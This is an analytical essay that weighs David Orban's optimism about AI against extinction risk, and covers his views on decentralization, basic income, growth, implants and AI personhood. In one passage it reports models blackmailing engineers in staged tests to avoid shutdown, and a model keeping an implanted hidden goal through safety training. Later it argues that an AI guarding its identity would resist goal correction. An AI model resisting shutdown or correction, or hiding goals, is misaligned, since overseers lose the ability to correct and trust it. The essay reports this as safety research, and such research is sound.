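Orban compares the optimist in a safe world with the pessimist in a dangerous one. Nobody can choose which world we are in, so we should compare their policies in the same world. Let q be the probability that AI is dangerous, G the gain from pressing ahead if it is safe, and L the loss if it isn't. Pressing ahead is better on average when (1 − q)G > qL, or equivalently when q < G/(G + L).

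For a founder who risks 1 to gain 20, the threshold is about 95%, so the venture is worth trying even if it will probably fail. Orban knows startups best, and his advice suits them. If the loss is 99 times as large as the gain, the threshold drops to 1%. Human extinction would be permanent and would wipe out every later gain, so L is very large. Optimism can change q only through what optimists do. It lowers the danger if it draws people into safety research and raises it if it persuades them that the research is unnecessary.

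The keynote also contains the best reply to what Orban says about pessimists. He told his audience in Dubai that frightening stories sometimes become "self-preventing prophecies", and he mentioned the telescopes used to look for asteroids that could hit the Earth. An astronomer whose warning gets an asteroid deflected was right about the danger and made things better for everyone. *AI 2027* is a story of this kind, and Orban recommended it for much the same reason. The pessimist in his Adnkronos example thinks effort is hopeless and says "I won't even try". Kokotajlo and his co-authors fear the default outcome, but they also wrote an ending in which effort succeeds.

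### Mistakes by the million

Orban's third argument is that we learn by trying things. In Dubai, he said that the internet had made us a thousand times more able to make mistakes and survive them, and that with AI "we'll make mistakes by the million and learn from them". He told Adnkronos that Google was not the first search engine and Facebook was not the first social network. He added that failed entrepreneurs no longer go to debtors' prison, so more people can risk trying.

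Someone survives each of these mistakes and can learn from it. Lanzara asked Orban how to avoid the other kind, "potentially fatal mistakes". In reply, Orban asked which past methods had worked and how we could improve them, then praised scientific research. But none of those methods has been tested by a mistake that ended civilization, or we would not be here to review it. Our survival so far is therefore weak evidence of how well they would handle one.

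This gets worse as mistakes accumulate. If each mistake independently has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the chance that we survive a million mistakes is about 37%. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist whose work Orban raised with Mosconi, made a similar point at a conference in Sydney. According to The Strategist, he said it was "very unlikely" that every model from every company would forever avoid a big mistake. The Strategist puts his estimate of the probability of doom close to 100%.

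That estimate assumes the risk stays constant, which it may not. If the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every year, the total over all time stays below 2%. So learning from small mistakes could still save us, provided it reduces the risk of large ones quickly enough.

Orban's principle that a disaster "must be handled before the fact" is the right one for AI, though he applied it to the climate. In *Guest on The Futurists Live*, a 2024 conversation with the futurist Brett King, he described a heat wave that could kill millions of people within hours, too quickly for anyone to evacuate tens of millions. He also praised the human ability "to have our theories die instead of us", which means finding an error in a model or an experiment before it does harm. With AI, that depends on whether a staged failure teaches developers enough to prevent a real one.

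Anthropic's work on blackmail is an encouraging case because researchers found the problem in fictional tests and changed the training without any real engineer being harmed. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers in these tests to avoid a shutdown. The newsletter item *How Anthropic aligns its models* attributes the behavior to the models' initial training, which later training on ordinary chats had not corrected because it did not cover agents that use tools. Anthropic then taught Claude to reason about ethical dilemmas rather than only imitate good conduct. Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed engineers up to 96% of the time, but according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in this test.

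The harder problem is whether such lessons carry over to situations nobody has staged. Kutasov and colleagues found that training directly on cases like the test improved the score but not the results of separate audits, while training on ethical advice carried over better. Mosconi had told Orban about a more troubling result, in which researchers deliberately gave a model a hidden goal and it kept the goal through standard safety training. Mosconi called this a toy example, but it does mean that a model can still have a mistake after safety training, and people can't learn from it if they haven't noticed it.

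### Slowing down alone and slowing down together

In the Adnkronos interview, Orban called it illusory to avoid AI or slow it down, as many people want to, because this cannot bring back the stability of the past. He said that a nation that chooses to slow down in a competitive world economy "reduces itself to poverty".

He is probably right about a country that gives up AI by itself, at least in relative terms. He cites projections of economic growth as high as 100% a year. If a rival grew at that rate for five years while a country that started at the same size grew at 3%, the slower country would end up with under 4% of the rival's output. It would still be 16% richer than before, but in a very weak position to defend itself or bargain. Some people who favor a pause share his concern. In *Mati's introduction to pausing giant AI experiments*, Mati writes that individual labs pausing alone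 for six months in 2023 would likely have had a negative effect, but also wants humanity to get better at pausing together.

People who fear losing control of AI mostly want more time rather than a return to the old stability. Orban understood this when he asked Mosconi the "600 years" question. People with this fear can still accept AI, because a country can use today's models in its hospitals and offices while limiting the training of stronger ones. Some of these people are futurists like Orban. Mindplex's *Beneficial AGI Summit 2025* describes a summit where David Wood and Gregory Stock defended a precautionary approach to AGI against Ben Goertzel and Max More.

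Orban's point about poverty is a reason for countries to slow down together, since each can then hold back without falling behind. They do so in the better ending of *AI 2027*. In Orban's summary, a deal with China ensures that only trustworthy hardware runs powerful AI, and AI successors later explore the universe while humans remain. The countries give up some speed but keep most of what he hopes for. The scenario is fiction, so it shows that the option makes sense but not that governments would take it.

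Governments' incentives to cheat on an AI agreement depend on whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a superintelligence would make whoever controlled it enormously powerful, which is a strong temptation to cheat. But he also questioned whether it makes sense to talk about controlling one. If it doesn't, whoever builds it first loses along with everyone else, and a government that understood this would have much less reason to cheat. Inspectors would still have to find out who was training which AI systems.

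Governments are a long way from such a deal. In February 2026, at a session in New Delhi, the head of the OECD stressed transparency and incident reporting, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). In the spring, Senator Bernie Sanders brought two Chinese experts into a discussion on Capitol Hill about risks that no country can manage alone. Pekingnology noted that Washington and Beijing were then considering whether to put AI on the agenda of a presidential summit.

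The best argument on Orban's side is that even a coordinated delay would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. If AI drivers would save a million people a year, a one-year delay would result in as many expected deaths as a 1-in-8,000 chance of killing all eight billion of us. Counting only people alive now, the delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.01 percentage points. Orban also expects cures for diabetes and Alzheimer's. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, and if superintelligence could prevent all of those deaths, the delay would have to cut the risk by about 0.75 points. Someone who thinks the danger is tiny, or that an extra year would do little to reduce it, can reasonably side with Orban. But that judgment depends on an estimate of the risk, which Orban doesn't give.

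### Private gains and social harm

For *The AI Paradox Report*, Orban (2025) also surveyed 23 early adopters of AI. Fourteen of them (61%) saw high personal benefits but worried about AI's effect on society. Three expected AI to benefit both themselves and society, five expected neither, and one expected it to help society more than themselves. On a scale of 0 to 10, respondents were most concerned about the loss of a shared sense of what is true (7.0), followed by economic inequality (6.9), and least concerned about jobs (4.1).

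Orban acknowledges that the sample is small and unrepresentative. Even with a random sample of this size, the true share could plausibly lie between about 41% and 78%. He told his Dubai audience that people's hopes for themselves and their fears for society both grow the longer they use AI, but he questioned each person only once and reconstructed the earlier stages afterwards. Losing control of AI was not among the eight concerns he scored, so the survey did not measure how common that fear is.

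The basic pattern is still believable. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Beyond the hype* describes a "privacy paradox" among early users of ChatGPT, and DC Journal cites a KPMG survey in which 61% of people used AI and 75% were concerned about negative outcomes.

In his written report, Orban calls these users' attitude "informed concern" and says they are not confused. He was less sympathetic on stage in Dubai, where he said that if each of us benefits, society must benefit too, "as long as we want it to".

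This is true if "benefits" means that each person comes out ahead after counting the harm they suffer from everyone else's use of AI. But the respondents were describing only what they get from their own use. Suppose 1,000 people each gain 10 from using AI, and each person's use does 15 of harm, spread evenly over the group. Everyone gains 10 and suffers 15, so everyone is worse off by 5. Yet anyone who stopped would lose 10 and avoid only 0.015 of harm, so they all keep using it, and they can all truthfully say that AI helps them.

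Fake evidence and mass-produced text could easily work like this, because the person who makes them saves time while everyone else finds it harder to know what to believe. Orban reports an attitude that almost defines the problem: "AI makes me more productive, but I worry about everyone else using it". The thousand people in the example would need a rule that applied to all of them, because even if they wanted a better result, each would still gain by carrying on. In his written report, Orban recommends some rules, including laws on deepfakes, and also asks AI companies to watermark their models' output.

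## How does Orban think people and AIs should share the future?

Orban distrusts central authorities, which usually make the rules that bind everyone. He wants power and knowledge spread widely, an income for everyone whether or not they have a job, closer physical links between people and machines, and rights for AIs. These ideas fit together less well than he suggests, mainly because everyone can use AI while a few companies own the computers that run it.

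### Power without a center

In his 2024 conversation with Brett King, Orban said a society's resilience depends on education and empowerment. He thinks people who lack knowledge, or cannot act on it, are exposed to whatever others decide for them, and that governments often decide badly. In his view, everyone adapts faster when people can quickly judge a decision and respond to it.

He had turned this attitude into a theory years earlier. He uses "network society" to mean a society organised through decentralized networks instead of central hierarchies. The Kurzweil Library's *Network Society* (2016) announced a London event on the idea, and Orban set out its "Fundamental Thesis" at about the same time. He argued that large social changes last only when technology can sustain them, and that decentralized technologies now outperform centralized ones and will therefore undermine the functions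 the nation state rests on. He lists eight of these functions and what challenges each: energy (solar panels), manufacturing (3D printing), food (vertical farms), health (self-tracking), education (online courses), finance (Bitcoin), security (platforms like Airbnb) and policymaking (open data and direct democracy).

In the interview *On Decentralization and Network Societies*, Orban says that states will probably keep some role, with network societies as a new layer on top. But in *Jolting Decentralization*, Orban (2021) called decentralization the "unstoppable consequence" of the new technologies.

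In Orban's Airbnb example, the homes belong to millions of people, but one company checks identities, stores reputations and sets the rules. Orban also told King that 30 people run the infrastructure of Telegram, a messaging service with almost a billion users. He meant this to show how few workers a modern company needs, but it shows just as well how few people can control a network.

AI follows the same pattern because the chips that train a model have to keep exchanging results, which is much faster inside a data center. For a model with a trillion adjustable numbers of two bytes each, sending one full set of updates takes about 44 hours over a home connection of 100 megabits a second, and 40 seconds over a 400-gigabit link in a data center. Researchers have found ways to exchange updates less often, but the most advanced training still favors whoever can put the most chips in one place.

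A finished model is much easier to decentralize, since its developer can publish it for anyone to download. Whether that is wise depends on how the people who receive it make decisions. In *DAOs Promise to Scale to Meet Our Challenges*, Orban (2022) warned that hierarchies "can efficiently make fatal decisions". He favored decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, whose members vote and whose rules run as software on a shared digital ledger. If 100 people vote and each independently has a 30% chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong less than once in 10,000 votes. But if 100 groups can each release a dangerous AI without asking the others, and each has a 1% chance of doing so, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Orban's argument therefore supports shared decisions, but not giving each group independent power to do something irreversible.

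Even shared decisions need a way to undo mistakes. Orban concedes that the first DAO failed because its code was full of bugs. In 2016 an attacker used one of those bugs to take about a third of its money, and investors got the money back because enough of the people running the ledger agreed to rewrite it.

One advantage of concentrated computing is that inspectors can watch a few huge data centers far more easily than millions of home computers. The better ending of *AI 2027* relies on such monitoring. It would be safer to decentralize authority over the data centers than the data centers themselves. Of Orban's eight challengers, only the last, direct democracy, would help much to decentralize that authority.

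### Rules for a fast technology

In his July 2025 paper, Orban is readier to rely on governments. He argues that they are too slow for a technology whose progress is speeding up, and suggests several remedies:

- continuous monitoring of AI progress, with more investment in foresight
- regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out products under supervision and under looser rules
- sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it
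- rapid response teams for new AI risks
- international cooperation

The case for acting quickly holds even if his jolting hypothesis is wrong. If an ability doubles every four months, it will be 64 times greater by the time a law that takes two years to pass is in place. Monitoring and response teams would shorten that delay, but the paper mentions each idea only in a phrase and doesn't specify what finding should trigger a response.

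Sunset clauses are riskier, because a distracted parliament could let a rule that requires safety tests lapse just as AI systems became more dangerous. A fixed review date, with the old rule in force until legislators replace it, would avoid this. Sunset clauses do work well for a rule that keeps a useful product off the market, because the rule expires if legislators do nothing.

International cooperation is in some tension with Orban's attitude to regulation elsewhere. In *The Evolving Architecture of Value, Technology, and Human Purpose*, he complains that regulators have repeatedly held back new technologies, and describes how cryptocurrency founders moved from Switzerland to Malta, Singapore and Dubai to make jurisdictions compete. AI companies could escape safety rules in the same way, and one of the main purposes of an international agreement would be to prevent this.

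### Work and worth

Orban sees the economy as open-ended, with no fixed list of jobs for machines to take, because people keep finding new things that others value. In his Dubai keynote, he pointed out that 1% of people can now feed everyone, and said that those who talk about jobs disappearing misunderstand this. He is right that there is no fixed amount of work. But the new work will pay people a living wage only if machines can't do it more cheaply, and AI may learn new jobs as quickly as people invent them.

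He also told his audience a joke in which a horse in 1910 reassures other horses that a car won't take their jobs, but "another horse driving a car will". He added that we are not horses and have to try to understand the future. Horses also couldn't vote or own shares in car companies, and that difference may matter more to people's incomes than how well they understand what is coming.

Orban's views on retraining have varied. In 2024 he called it "laughably offensive" to expect truck drivers, whose median age he put at 50, to become web developers when one driver could supervise a convoy of ten trucks. His 2025 paper recommends retraining along with social safety nets. In June 2026 he told Adnkronos that the real risk is training for a static world, and that new tasks appear faster than anyone can name them.

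AI may already be affecting young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found a 13% relative decline in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. A weak job market could explain part of the drop, because employers often stop hiring beginners first. The researchers accounted for problems affecting whole firms, which makes that explanation less likely, but the study doesn't prove that AI caused the decline.

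Orban advises students to build projects, publish them and become "so brilliant that companies can't afford not to hire them". This is good advice for one student, but it cannot work for a whole generation if there are fewer entry-level jobs, because not everyone can stand out.

His better answer for those who lose out is to stop measuring people by their jobs. He told King that the American social contract equates a person's value with economic output, so someone who produces nothing seems worthless. He wants society to recognize human worth separately from output. He calls universal basic income the most straightforward expression of that principle, because it would go to everyone unconditionally, whether or not they worked.

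King worried that a basic income would create a permanent lower class, with everyone else holding the jobs and assets. He also said that in about 70 trials, people on a basic income started businesses at three times the usual rate. Trials of this kind usually last a few years in economies with plenty of jobs and customers, so they are weak evidence of what would happen in a country where most work has gone. Money alone also can't give people a sense of purpose, and Orban admitted to King that he gives that question too little attention because he is in love with technology.

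### Growth, and the billionaire's smartphone

A basic income would be easy to afford if the economy grew as fast as Orban thinks it might. He cites projections of more than 100% growth a year, which would more than double the economy annually. He compares this with 2–3% a year in the twentieth century and a little over 2% *per decade* in the thousand years before it.

His history is roughly right. The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates imply that the world economy grew by about 0.2% a year from 1000 to 1820 and about 3% a year in the twentieth century. But growth had already sped up in the nineteenth century, and nearly half of the twentieth-century figure came from population growth. One tenfold rise also doesn't make the next one likely. Growth of 100% a year would be a further thirty- to fifty-fold increase in the rate, and power stations, mines and factories would also have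 to double every year or become far more productive.

Orban also said that it matters little whether the economy grows by 100% or 50% a year. After five years, it would be 32 times its original size at the higher rate and less than 8 times at the lower one. Either would be extraordinary, but a government planning pensions or power grids would need to know which to expect.

Orban's remark about the billionaire's smartphone is true of the phone, but the most capable AI runs in data centers, and the phone is mostly a way to reach them. Two people with identical phones are in very different positions if one can pay for a single AI assistant and the other for a million working day and night, and the owner of the data center earns money from both.

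Orban gives ownership more importance in his other work. He objects that American law bars people who aren't wealthy from many high-growth investments, and he hopes that digital tokens will let students and young workers buy small shares of property. That would help people with some savings, but those with none would still depend on wages or the state.

Suppose the economy produces 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners. After five doublings it produces 3,200. If the workers' share falls to 10%, they receive 320, over five times as much as before, while owners receive 2,880, 72 times as much as before. Orban is right that this isn't a zero-sum economy. But if the workers' share falls to 1%, they receive 32 and are poorer than when they started.

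In that last case, a tax of just 10% on the owners' income would bring in about 317, more than five times the original wages. Orban told his Dubai audience that people who want billionaires "taxed out of existence" would destroy everyone's dreams, but nothing so drastic is necessary here. However, someone has to collect the tax, and the network society is supposed to weaken the nation state. Orban concedes that shared gains depend on political choices, and those choices need a state strong enough to carry them out, even against owners who can move their money abroad.

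### Closer to the machines

Orban also expects the line between people and AIs to blur. He told Adnkronos that typing and talking are slow, so people and AIs have trouble understanding each other. Brain–computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain, already let some people paralyzed by ALS compose sentences that a computer speaks in a copy of their own voice. He thinks the first adventurous healthy people will be able to get them implanted within five years, and that within ten, many people will wonder how they could do without one, as they do with mobile phones today.

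The chip in Orban's own hand gives some reason to doubt this forecast. He points out that it uses the same contactless technology as phones, and that a phone is more convenient for paying at a café. Fifteen years later, the technology has spread without people needing surgery. A brain implant would have to do something for healthy people that a headset or a voice assistant could not, and do it well enough to justify an operation. Faster communication may not be enough, because a person writing a difficult letter usually spends more time thinking than typing.

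Many people would refuse an implant. Orban says that when he mentions his chip at conferences, a large share of the audience is curious and another significant share is horrified. He thinks each person has an "adaptation threshold", beyond which they find technology in the body unacceptable, and that society will have to negotiate limits once 50–60% of people reach theirs. His comparison with mobile phones also shows how a free choice can become an obligation. If employers come to expect the speed of someone with an implant, refusing one will be hard in much the way that living without a phone is now.

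He gives a deeper reason for change in his conversation with King. A *homeostatic* entity survives by staying as it is. A *homeodynamic* entity, his own term, keeps its identity while adapting to a rapidly changing environment. A herd can migrate a little further each year, but if it suddenly has to cross an ocean, it dies. Orban thinks AIs are much better than we are at adapting in this way and will soon dominate the world. He warns that living longer won't help us by itself, because it preserves us as we already are.

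It is unclear what "identity" means for an AI that can change its code, memory and hardware. If its identity includes its goals, an AI that protects its identity will resist developers' attempts to correct goals they got wrong. If its goals can change too, an AI that is safe today may not be safe after it adapts. Adaptability makes alignment harder in both cases, and Orban's distinction would be more useful if he specified what stays the same.

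### Rights for artificial persons

Orban imagines AIs taking part in the economy on their own behalf. He says autonomous agents will need cryptographic payment systems, and in 2022 he suggested that a DAO run by machines could be "very interesting". On 22 May 2026 he gave a talk at Bicocca, in Milan, called *Artificial Persons, Human Freedoms*, which he describes as being about the rights of AIs "as a path to flourishing". The title uses the legal term "artificial persons", which Local News Matters explains refers to corporations and other legal creations, while humans are "natural persons".

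Much depends on which rights an AI would have. In *Should AIs be people too?*, Brakel (2026) distinguishes "thin" from "thick" personhood. Thin personhood, which companies have, is chiefly the ability to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Thick personhood adds political rights such as voting and free speech. Brakel, writing for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, opposes both for AIs. Brakel cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered American voters said AI should always be a tool under human control.

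His most distinctive objection is that AIs can be copied. "One person, one vote" would mean little if a company could create a million voters overnight, and free speech for AIs could drown out human speech. This objection is decisive against giving AIs votes but much weaker against giving them property rights, because copying an AI does not increase the amount of property it owns.

The liability objection applies directly to thin personhood. Suppose a company can earn $500,000 from a project that has a 1% chance of causing $100 million of damage. The expected damage is $1 million, so the project should not go ahead. But if an AI with only $100,000 in assets is the only party anyone can sue, the expected liability is $1,000 and the project looks very profitable. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring insurance or keeping the company liable too, but personhood would then do less to settle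 who is responsible.

Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, a report for the Institute for Family Studies, shares this concern and adds that personhood would entrench the political power of AI developers. Ehrett also expects it to make relationships with AIs more acceptable, to the detriment of families, and to worsen attitudes towards people with disabilities. The last danger is real if lawmakers grant rights for cognitive ability, since some people would then seem to deserve fewer rights than a chatbot, but it is smaller if they grant rights for practical reasons, as they do with companies. Ehrett would rather treat AI as a tool and apply ordinary product-liability law.

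The best argument that AI rights would help *people* is about safety. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that property and enforceable contracts would give an AI more to lose from a fight. Like the case for cooperation in Orban's book, this argument weakens as AIs grow stronger, because a superintelligence could ignore the courts.

Property rights could even help create such an imbalance. Suppose AIs start with 1% of all wealth and reinvest everything at 10% a year, while human wealth grows at 3% because people also spend. After 75 years, the AIs would own 58% of the total without breaking any laws. Taxes or limits on ownership could prevent this, but they would have to be in place before the AIs and their backers became rich enough to lobby against them.

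Chesterman (2026), a law professor in Singapore, argues that existing law can handle near-term gaps in accountability, though superintelligence may eventually force a deeper change. A company can already give an AI agent a budget and let it negotiate contracts while the company remains responsible, which provides many of the economic benefits of personhood without its main dangers. If AIs turn out to be capable of suffering, they will deserve protection for their own sake, but that need not include property or votes, just as cruelty laws protect dogs without letting them own property.
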